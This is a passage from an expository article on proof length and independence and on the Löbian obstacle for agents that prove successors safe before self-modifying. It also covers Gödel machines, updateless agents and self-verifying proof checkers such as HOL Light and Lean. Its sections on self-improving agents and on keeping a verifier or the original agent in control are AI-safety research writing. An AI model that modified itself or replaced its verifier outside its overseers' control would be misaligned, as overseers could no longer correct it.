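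Friedman showed in 1979 that T needs at least n^ε symbols, for some positive ε that depends on T. Pudlák later showed that for many theories, including PA and ZF, a proof of length polynomial in n is enough. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for formulas of that complexity. T then proves that the axioms used are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1. Each n needs its own definition of truth, so these proofs do not combine into a single proof that T is consistent. The sentence S from earlier follows quickly from a statement of this kind, so its shortest PA proof has between 10^100 symbols and some fixed power of 10^100.

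Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T′ proves that a theory T is consistent, then T has no proofs of length polynomial in n that T′ is free of contradictions provable in at most n symbols. For example, T could be PA and T′ could be PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. A proof of the conjecture would prove that P ≠ NP, which helps explain why nobody has found one. If P = NP, then whenever a theory has no contradiction provable in at most n symbols, there is a short certificate of this that can be checked quickly. A theory with these certificates as axioms would have short proofs of bounded consistency for every consistent theory, contrary to the conjecture.

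A weaker form of the conjecture is that for each theory there is some other theory whose bounded consistency it cannot prove with short proofs. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) discusses its equivalence to the claim that no proof system for propositional logic is optimal, meaning that no system's proofs are always at most polynomially longer than those of every other system. If the weaker form is true, no fixed choice of axioms is best for all finite questions.

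The conjecture is plausible only if T′ is considerably stronger than T. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) adds to PA a weakened consistency statement that PA cannot prove, and shows that PA still has polynomial-length proofs of the new theory's bounded consistency. The weakened statement covers PA's induction axioms up to level n only if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at n, and PA cannot prove that the function has a value at every n.

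| Theory giving the proof that T has no contradiction up to n symbols | Length of proof |
|---|---|
| A theory that proves T consistent | About the number of digits in n |
| T itself | Polynomial in n, for theories such as PA and ZF |
| A theory that T proves consistent | More than any polynomial in n, if Pudlák is right |
| Any of these, by checking every string | Exponential in n |

Suppose an agent's theorem prover works in T and will never write a proof of more than 10^12 symbols. The agent needs to know only that T has no proof of a contradiction within that length. If it already accepts a theory that proves T consistent, it can establish this with little extra work. A proof in T itself may be short enough to store, but it is poor evidence, because T would also prove this statement if it had a contradiction within the bound.

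The agent might instead trust only some weaker theory and want to use it to justify trusting T. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a person in this position who cares only about proofs of feasible length. If the conjecture is true, any proof we can show her rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it may not persuade her to stop looking for a contradiction. But the conjecture is about how proof lengths grow, and doesn't give the length of the proof for n = 10^12. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) points out that we can always make the statement for one fixed bound easy to prove by adding it as an axiom. That doesn't help an agent that has no other reason to believe the axiom.

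### Whether automated search can settle hard open problems

Dean and Naibo use results about proof length and computing time to argue that AI will not make open mathematical problems much easier to settle. They argue that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that deciding which statements are provable is a problem so computationally complex that no computer we can build could solve it in general.

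Independence is not essential to their argument. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication has no independent statements, yet some of its sentences are extremely hard to decide. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every algorithm that decides the theory and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes the algorithm more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps. When cn reaches 9, this is more than 10^154 steps. For any set of axioms that a computer can recognise quickly, the shortest proofs of some true sentences are also doubly exponential in the length of the sentence. More intelligence would not help with these sentences, because their proofs are too long to write.

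These are worst cases, and Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions mathematicians care about could be easier. They write that it would be "highly germane" if automated techniques had already resolved a longstanding open question, but they know of no high-profile example. They argue that three lesser successes each came from brute-force search for a finite object. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the open questions they list, with a proof short enough to write out. The hypothesis is equivalent to a universal statement, so a finite search through cases could not have confirmed it. By their own standard, the proof is strong evidence against their conclusion about AI, although the theorems about worst cases still hold.

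### Whether any such question has consequences

A statement that covers a huge number of cases can still have a proof short enough to write. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, but engineers can prove it correct with algebra that follows the circuit's structure.

One of Dean and Naibo's examples comes closer to the limit. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues proved that however we colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three of them with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. Their proof took about 200 terabytes. Nobody has shown that a much shorter one is impossible, and no practical decision is known to depend on the answer.

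Encryption is a better candidate. Banks and governments have a large stake in questions such as whether any program of at most a million bits can recover a 128-bit key from a certain amount of data within 2^80 steps. This question is finite, but there are too many programs to check them all. A short proof that no such program exists may or may not be possible. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* explains that conjectures like Pudlák's leave such cases open because they concern growth as problems get larger, while security depends on objects of a fixed size.

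Mathematicians have proved that some finite questions can be settled only by proofs too long to write, but these questions have no known practical consequences. For the finite questions that do matter, nobody has proved that every proof must be long. An agent choosing an encryption key can estimate the chance of a successful attack from how long skilled attackers have failed. It can also choose a longer key, which usually takes little extra computation and makes the decision depend less on how good the best attack is.

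## An agent that must prove its successor safe

An agent choosing an encryption key can act on an estimate of the risk, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied an agent that acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action meets its goal. If the action is to build a successor that follows the same rule, the natural argument for building it uses a statement that the agent cannot prove from those axioms.

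### Why the agent needs to trust its own proofs

Let T be the agent's theory, for example ZFC, and call an action safe if it meets the agent's goal. The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. Suppose it is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same rule and the same theory. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that

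- if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.

To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that

- if the successor takes an action b, then b is safe.

The step between them is "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b the successor might take. This is a reflection principle, a statement within a theory that if the theory proves something, then it is true.

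The agent could do without the principle if it predicted each of its successor's actions and proved them all safe. But an agent that can predict all of its successor's actions is already as capable as the successor, so it gains little by building one. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. They conclude that an agent has to reason abstractly about smarter successors.

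### Löb's theorem

M. H. Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Let T be a theory that contains enough arithmetic, such as PA or ZFC, and let φ be any sentence. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In the proof, □φ stands for the sentence "T proves φ". Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves L, then φ". We assume that T proves □φ → φ.

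1. T proves L → (□L → φ), because of how we chose L.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → φ)), because it can check the proof from step 1.
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), because it can show that a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
4. T proves □L → □□L, because it can show that whenever a sentence has a proof, T can verify that proof.
5. T proves □L → □φ, from steps 3 and 4.
6. T proves □L → φ, from step 5 and the assumption.
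7. T proves L, because L is equivalent to the sentence in step 6.
8. T proves □L, because it can check the proof from step 7.
9. T proves φ, from steps 6 and 8.

If φ is 0 = 1, the assumption amounts to T proving its own consistency, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now let φ be "b is safe". If T proved the reflection principle for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, so the agent could take any action. If T also proved that some action is unsafe, it would be inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot justify approving a successor that uses T on the grounds that the successor acts only on proofs, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

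The obstacle is a case of independence. Suppose T is sound but does not prove that b is safe. Then the reflection principle for b is true, so T does not refute it. By Löb's theorem, T does not prove it either.

Changing the definition of an acceptable action doesn't help. Suppose we call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then, for any action b, "if T proves that b is acceptable, b is acceptable" is true by definition, so T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable.

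### The procrastination paradox

Letting an agent trust its own proofs can lead it to put off its goal forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an example. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed later. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

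An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring this paradox back.

### Why a limit on proof length is not enough

A real agent can write proofs only up to some number of symbols, k. For any particular k, T does prove "if T has a proof of φ with at most k symbols, then φ". But as with proofs of bounded consistency, the proof of this statement may be longer than k. The parent may therefore need a higher limit than its successor, and the limit may have to fall with each generation.

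A single argument that covers every limit would avoid this, but Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, restated in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), shows why such an argument is not available in general. Suppose T proves, for all large k at once, that if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ is true. Then for every k above some threshold, φ has a proof of at most k symbols. So if φ is "b is safe", the agent could have proved b safe directly. Nobody knows exactly how much longer proofs become in this argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and says that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument from a proof of possibility into an estimate of the resources required.

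### Giving each generation a weaker theory

A stronger theory can prove T sound, though T itself cannot. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be ZFC plus every statement of the form "if ZFC proves φ, then φ", and let T₂ be T₁ plus every statement of the form "if T₁ proves φ, then φ". Consider three generations of agents.

| Agent | Theory it acts on | Proves that a search for a contradiction in ZFC never halts? | Proves that a search for a contradiction in T₁ never halts? |
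|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | T₂ | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | T₁ | Yes | No |
| Carl | T₀ (ZFC) | No | No |

Anna can prove that Ben takes an action only if T₁ proves it safe. Her own axioms include the statement that whatever T₁ proves is true, so she can prove that Ben's actions are safe and approve him. One of those actions may be to build Carl. Anna doesn't have to examine Carl's design, because Ben will build Carl only after proving in T₁ that doing so is safe. Ben approves Carl by the same argument, using the axiom that whatever ZFC proves is true.

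Carl has no such axiom. He cannot use this argument to approve another agent that acts on ZFC, and must choose a successor with a theory that ZFC can prove sound, such as PA. That successor could not prove, for instance, that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting from T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches ZFC. All the theories in this sequence are consistent if ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal is. Designers could start higher, with a theory T_ω that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and continue through larger ordinals. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the rewrites would still run out. Each rewrite also reduces what the agent can prove, although the agent rewrites itself in order to improve.

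### Keeping the verifier fixed

The loss of strength comes from requiring each agent to prove that its successor's proof system is sound. A designer can avoid this loss by keeping the proof system fixed. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. It accepts a new version only with a proof that the version is safe until the next replacement, and only if the part that handles replacements is unchanged. The designers need to establish only once that the proof checker is correct and that its logic is sound. By induction, every later version is then safe.

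The drawback is that the system can't redesign the part that approves changes. The method suits rules that each version can obey by itself, such as leaving a file alone. It is harder to use when a version's value depends on what later versions choose to do.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another way for a self-modifying AI to keep the verifier, which is to let the successor think but not act. The successor searches for proofs and passes them to the original agent, which checks each one before acting. This works because, for any particular string m and sentence φ, PA proves "if m is a proof of φ, then φ". If m is a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and if m is not, PA proves that it is not. The original agent therefore never has to accept a proof it hasn't seen, but it has to remain in control for as long as the successor operates.

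### Artemov's consistency proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency if we read consistency as a series of statements, one for each n, that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) defines the kind of proof he means, a selector proof, as a procedure that produces a proof of the nth statement for each n, together with a proof in PA that the procedure always works.

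This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, which is about the single statement that no n encodes such a proof. But a selector proof of this kind doesn't give the agent what it needs, because it is no evidence that PA is consistent. A very simple procedure also meets the definition of a selector proof. Given n, it checks whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, the check itself is a proof of the nth statement. If so, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove the nth statement anyway. PA can verify that this procedure always works, and the procedure would work even if PA were inconsistent.

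To conclude that all the statements are true, the agent would have to trust the procedure's proofs, which is the reflection principle again. ZFC is in a similar position. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC proves that, for any finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that those axioms are consistent. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, yet ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

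### Endless chains of theories

Instead of weaker and weaker theories, we could try a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on in which each theory includes PA and the statement that the next theory is sound. The simplest version is inconsistent. Each axiom of S₀ has a counterpart in S₁ with the subscripts raised by one, so S₀ can show that S₁ proves the same things about actions. Since S₀ also includes the statement that S₁ is sound, it proves itself sound.

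Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the contradiction by adding a condition to the statement in Sₙ that the next theory is sound. The statement now applies unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can verify for any particular n that it encodes no such proof, but cannot prove this for all n, which the argument from raising the numbers would require. The resulting theories are consistent, but they prove that ZF is inconsistent, because if ZF were consistent, no n would encode such a proof and the contradiction would return. An agent that acted on these theories would expect a search for a contradiction in ZF to halt.

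Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next is sound for universal statements, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world" in a computable environment. Fallenstein and Soares show that this is enough for some agents that compare expected payoffs. If later payoffs are discounted so that the total is finite, the payoff so far is always a lower bound on the total, and adding the most that could still follow gives an upper bound. A new action is at least as good as the fallback if each of its upper bounds is at least as high as every lower bound for the fallback. Because this condition is a universal statement, the agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. The method does not cover goals such as eventually pressing a button, because "the button gets pressed at some time" is not a universal statement.

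### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and a weakened reflection principle: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The theory is consistent because we can interpret κ as any natural number. When κ is 0, the new principle is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the principle requires when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

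A simplified version of the resulting agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps. Suppose it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. When κ is above 0, the weakened principle implies that any action the successor takes will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so if that step is safe, the agent can prove that building it is safe for κ steps. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. A participant in the forum discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never learns anything about κ, so the chain of successors does not end.

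We can see from outside the agent's theory that a proof of safety for κ steps guarantees safety for every finite number of steps, because the theory's theorems are true for every value of κ. The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself. It can prove that its theory is consistent if κ is above 0, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that κ is above 0. The drawback is that the agent's goals have to be stated in terms of κ, which has no clear meaning for the agent.

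Fallenstein and Kumar built a related method, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4. Here the number, t, counts the updates for which a system and the versions it permits must stay safe. To prove safety for t updates, the outer proof assumes t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, while the proof that accompanies a new version assumes only t. Each replacement reduces both the remaining updates and the assumed cardinals by one, so the same argument works for the next version. The method requires assuming that, for every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a larger kind that set theorists commonly consider. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of these reflection principles but left their use in a working self-modifying system to future work.

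### Self-trust with probabilities

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) tried replacing proofs with probabilities. They showed that a system can coherently assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, so that whenever the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact. This gives the system nearly complete information about its own probabilities, but it cannot always identify their exact values. For instance, a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 50% gets a probability of exactly 50%, and the system cannot settle whether that probability is below 50%.

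No feasible computation can produce these probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares also report that an agent that relies on them faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as before.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, whose title refers to statistical independence, considers a less demanding kind of reasoner that estimates a quantity from the arguments it has seen and revises the estimate when it sees more. This reasoner could raise its estimate after learning only that a good argument for doing so exists. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because later arguments can overturn the estimate.

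Another option is to change the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, and proposes two that remain consistent. A logic can keep the rule that whatever an agent knows is true only if it restricts something that Löb's proof uses.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

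Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that much of the early work concerned agents that need only reach some threshold of acceptability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead consider agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, and ask whether such an agent would ever prefer to modify itself. These agents do not need to prove anything about their successors before acting.

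Some agents would want to change themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. After the coin lands on heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. But before the flip, committing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the agent would like to change itself into one that pays.

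Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it already pays. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations together, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately and can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent must press a red or a green button twice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

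Their first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if utility depends only on outward behaviour. Under that assumption, every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative that behaves the same way without any modification. The proof is easy because UDT 1.1 makes one enormous calculation at the start, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

The second theorem gives the same result for UDT 1.0 if we also assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its actions. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it assumes from the start that the agent's choices fit together well. Their third theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decision procedure and makes five assumptions.

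| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not another self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and then freely choosing the response it would have forced. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response is best" as from the best particular response, even if it does not know which that is. |
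| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it will judge best separately also belongs to the best combination of responses. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility. |

Suppose a self-modification would force a certain response to another observation. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a free response to that observation. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it takes the best ordinary action and leaves the response to be the one in the best combination. Under the last two assumptions, the agent will choose that response anyway. Some ordinary action is therefore at least as good as the self-modification.

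The agent must know how good its response will be, but not which response it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also describe their results as mathematical sketches. The theorems don't address whether the agent's utility function is good, so an agent with a harmful goal would be just as content to stay as it is.

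A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, makes weaker assumptions. If the agent underestimates its future response by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best ordinary action. Errors about coordination and about the agent's own decision procedure add to this bound. The manuscript then considers an agent that learns from repeated choices and takes its probabilities from a modified logical inductor. Under further assumptions about how its choices interact, the average amount by which it overvalues self-modification tends to zero.

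An agent whose average error tends to zero can still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, it could overvalue self-modification on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single bad modification may do lasting damage. Demski and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never observes all the consequences in finite time.

### Can designers choose successors that are easy to verify?

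In a 2013 online discussion, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI and verification, questioned whether the Löbian obstacle mattered in practice. He pointed out that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but that designers choose the program. They can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which groups might lead to which others. If no path through the groups leads to a dangerous one, the program is safe. Analysts have used such methods successfully on fairly complex systems. This approach would reject some safe successors, but Steinhardt did not think that was much of a restriction.

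Fallenstein replied that the obstacle is trusting distant successors, not undecidable properties of programs. The research had started from the idea of accepting only successors that come with a proof of safety, and Fallenstein agreed that rejecting some safe programs was acceptable. But if each AI designs a smarter one, the millionth will use principles that the first cannot understand, so nobody can check its design in advance. The first can trust it only through a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors because it acts only on sound proofs. Fallenstein added that Steinhardt was implicitly using this argument when he said that an AI that requires proofs would be safe.

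Fallenstein is right that the two problems differ. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies the undecidability of whether a modification improves an agent. Its limits do not apply if the agent evaluates changes over a bounded period or chooses from a finite list. The Löbian obstacle can arise even if the agent considers only one successor with exactly the same code.

Fallenstein's argument does not show that the first AI must be able to prove the whole chain safe. The designers can make that argument themselves, assuming that T is sound, and build an AI whose verifier never changes. Each generation then has to check only the next one. Even if the millionth AI is hard to understand, the 999,999th still has to supply a proof that the fixed verifier accepts. Some useful successors would be too hard to verify, which is a real drawback, but it comes from the difficulty of finding proofs,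 not from independence.

Steinhardt also asked for a concrete example and said that it would be surprising if human reasoning met this obstacle. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning should not meet it, but thought such reasoning too unreliable for an AI that might modify itself billions of times. If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, about a thousand would do so. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per change would have to be below one in a hundred billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that confidence without formal proofs.

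Proofs would not guarantee it either, because a proof about the physical world depends on a model of that world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent must assume some probabilities for how its environment behaves and whether its memory is reliable, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This problem affects proofs about a successor's source code less, and Fallenstein expected an AI to use proofs for that purpose.

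The Löbian obstacle is the clearest case in which independence can change what an agent does. The missing statement is independent of T if T is sound, and an agent that insists on proofs in T may turn down a good successor because it cannot prove that statement. But the designers cause this problem when they let the agent act only on such proofs. Anyone who believes that T is sound already has a good reason to build the successor. *Escaping the Loebian obstacle* argues that the obstacle is therefore not genuine, since an agent can hold this belief outside its formal theory. A commenter objected that if the belief is not an axiom, it must affect the agent's actions in some other way. A fixed verifier answers this objection because its designers build their trust in T into the rule for accepting new versions.

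A finite horizon weakens the obstacle further because T can then settle whether a successor is safe, though the proof may have to be very long. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Independence remains a serious problem for an agent that must prove claims about an unlimited future and also be free to replace its own verifier.

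### Gödel machines

The best-known design for a self-improving agent that relies on proofs is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It runs an initial program alongside a search for proofs. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it proves that switching to the new program now gives a higher expected utility than continuing as before. The utility function accounts for future rewards and computing time.

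Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies to this design. A Gödel machine cannot use the general argument to approve another Gödel machine with the same theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback, which is to stay a Gödel machine. To do so, it would have to rule out that the fallback would do equally well. But it can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that it would later find a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some excellent action is best, and take that action by luck.

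The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 drops the requirement of proof. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it, the system searches over self-modifying coding agents, keeps an archive of versions and evaluates them on benchmarks. The language models that the agents call stay fixed. Because the system accepts changes based on test results, Löb's theorem does not restrict it.

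Those results cover only the tested tasks. They do not show how a new version will behave elsewhere, or whether it will produce good versions of its own. In later experiments, an agent's benchmark score was only weakly correlated with how much its descendants improved.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle course. The system accepts a change only if there is enough statistical evidence that it improves a specified measure, and it divides a fixed allowance for error among all the changes it will ever make. For example, it could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the next and so on, for a total of at most 5%. The evidence required grows with each change, so the system becomes more likely to miss real improvements.

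Proofs may also become more practical. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring proofs again for changes to self-modifying programs. Such a system could use proofs for most of its changes and meet the Löbian obstacle only when it tried to replace the verifier with one it could not show was equivalent.

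## Proof checkers that verify themselves

An AI that changes itself only when it has a proof relies on the program that checks the proof. Mathematicians and engineers likewise rely on proof assistants such as HOL Light, Rocq and Lean, and since 2006 several groups have tried to prove these programs correct. Gödel's second theorem limits what they can prove. If a checker accepts every proof that its logic allows, then showing that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction also shows that the logic is consistent.

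Most proof assistants leave the final check to a small program, the kernel. The rest of the software helps people or AI systems construct a proof, so a mistake there should not produce a false theorem. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement. Such a bug can arise because the logic itself is inconsistent or because the kernel implements a consistent logic incorrectly.

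Harrison (2006) reports in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, had errors of both kinds. The error in the logic was an overly permissive rule for definitions, which would have let a user define c as the claim "any two objects of type α are equal", where α can be any type. Then c is true when α has one object and false when it has two.

The programming error involved variable names. In HOL, two different variables can both be named x if their types differ. For example, a function whose input is a truth value x and whose output is another x, of type α, ignores its input. If a user replaces α with the type of truth values and the kernel doesn't rename either variable, the two variables merge and the function returns its input instead.

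### Harrison's verification of HOL Light

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code. Harrison restated most of it as definitions in HOL Light's own logic, then used HOL Light to prove that every theorem the restated rules can produce is true in a model built from sets.

Here, the limit from Gödel's theorem is that HOL cannot prove the existence of a set large enough to build a model of HOL. HOL has a type of truth values, a type of "individuals", and a type of functions between any two types. Its axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. A model therefore needs a set as large as the set N of natural numbers, another as large as the set of all subsets of N, another as large as the set of all subsets of that one, and so on. HOL can prove that each of these sets exists, but not that any one set is big enough to contain them all.

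Harrison got around this in two ways. In one proof, he removed the axiom of infinity from the system he was checking. The model can then have just one individual, so every type is finite and the whole model fits inside N. Ordinary HOL Light can therefore prove that HOL without infinity is consistent.

In the other proof, he kept the axiom of infinity and gave HOL Light an extra axiom, which is that some set is larger than N and also larger than the set of all subsets of any set smaller than itself. HOL Light with this axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent. ZF already proves the axiom, so someone who accepts ZFC assumes nothing extra by adding it.

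The two proofs are almost identical, since both rely on the same fact about the sizes of sets. The proof for the version without infinity needed no extra axiom, and it still covers the code that worried Harrison most, which renames variables. He observes that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved this renaming, and that these bugs lead to a contradiction whether or not the axiom of infinity is present.

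A bug in HOL Light could have allowed it to "prove" its own correctness. Harrison argues that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to appear in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but is unlikely to have the same bug because its internal design is very different.

Harrison's verification of the HOL Light kernel left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it covered a mathematical model of the code rather than the code itself. Harrison knew of one problem that the model did not include. OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, allowed programs to alter strings after creating them, which weakened the protection around the kernel's data.

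### Later verifications and their assumptions

Later projects closed these gaps. Myreen, Owens and Kumar produced a verified implementation of each of the kernel's functions. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and proved that a kernel written in CakeML, a language designed for verification, follows the logic. Kumar (2016) combined this work with a verified compiler. Candle, a proof assistant modelled on HOL Light, extends the guarantee to the machine code the computer runs.

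The soundness theorems in this line of work explicitly assume that a large enough universe of sets exists. This assumption serves the same purpose as Harrison's extra axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar built their reflection principles, which assume inaccessible cardinals, on the same formal account of HOL.

The MetaCoq project verified a checker for the core of Rocq, using Rocq. To decide whether two expressions are equal, Rocq computes with both of them, so the checker might never finish if a computation ran forever. MetaCoq takes as an axiom that computation terminates for every expression that obeys the typing rules. This is a Π2 statement, like "this program halts on every input". It implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would have to compute down to a basic proof of "false", and none exists. Rocq therefore cannot prove the axiom for all of its own logic,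 if that logic is consistent.

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) described a second complete checker for Lean, which he wrote in Lean itself and began to verify. It is 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. In August 2026, his consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the data types that users build from basic cases, such as lists and trees. By December, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it.

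Joachim Breitner had meanwhile tried a different approach, asking Claude in July to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. Every proof it accepted would have come with its own justification, though this would have proved nothing about the checker in general. The extra bookkeeping made the checker too slow, and he gave it up.

He then supervised Claude in writing another checker, con-leche, and a proof that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. The proof assumes that the set theory is itself consistent. The kernel is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

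Lean has an endless series of universes, each a collection of types that contains the universes before it. Lean can use a higher universe to build a model for proofs that stay within the lower ones. But a checker has to handle proofs that use any number of universes, and a single Lean proof can use only finitely many. Similarly, PA can prove each case for towers of ω, but no single PA proof covers them all.

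### How strong these logics are

HOL is weaker than ZFC, since ZF proves that Harrison's model exists and hence that HOL is consistent. Lean is stronger than ZFC. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. The same holds for Rocq's logic with a form of the axiom of choice.

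Bresolin and Mamino go further and prove that Lean and that extension of ZFC prove exactly the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic. This language covers claims about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, including every claim about whether a program halts. Lean can therefore prove that the 215-state machine which searches ZF for a contradiction runs forever.

Proving that ZF is consistent takes much less than the whole of Lean. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) does it with two of Lean's universes and the principle that every statement is true or false. Logicians had expected that, without an axiom of choice, this system would be much weaker than ZF.

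| Logic | Strength compared with ZFC | Verification | What the verification assumes beyond the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL without infinity | Far weaker | Harrison, in HOL Light | The axiom of infinity, which HOL Light already has |
| HOL | Weaker | Harrison; Kumar and colleagues; Candle | A larger universe of sets |
| Rocq | Stronger, with a form of choice | MetaCoq, for a core of Rocq | Computation in Rocq always terminates |
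| Lean | Stronger | con-leche, in Lean | The set theory behind the model is consistent |

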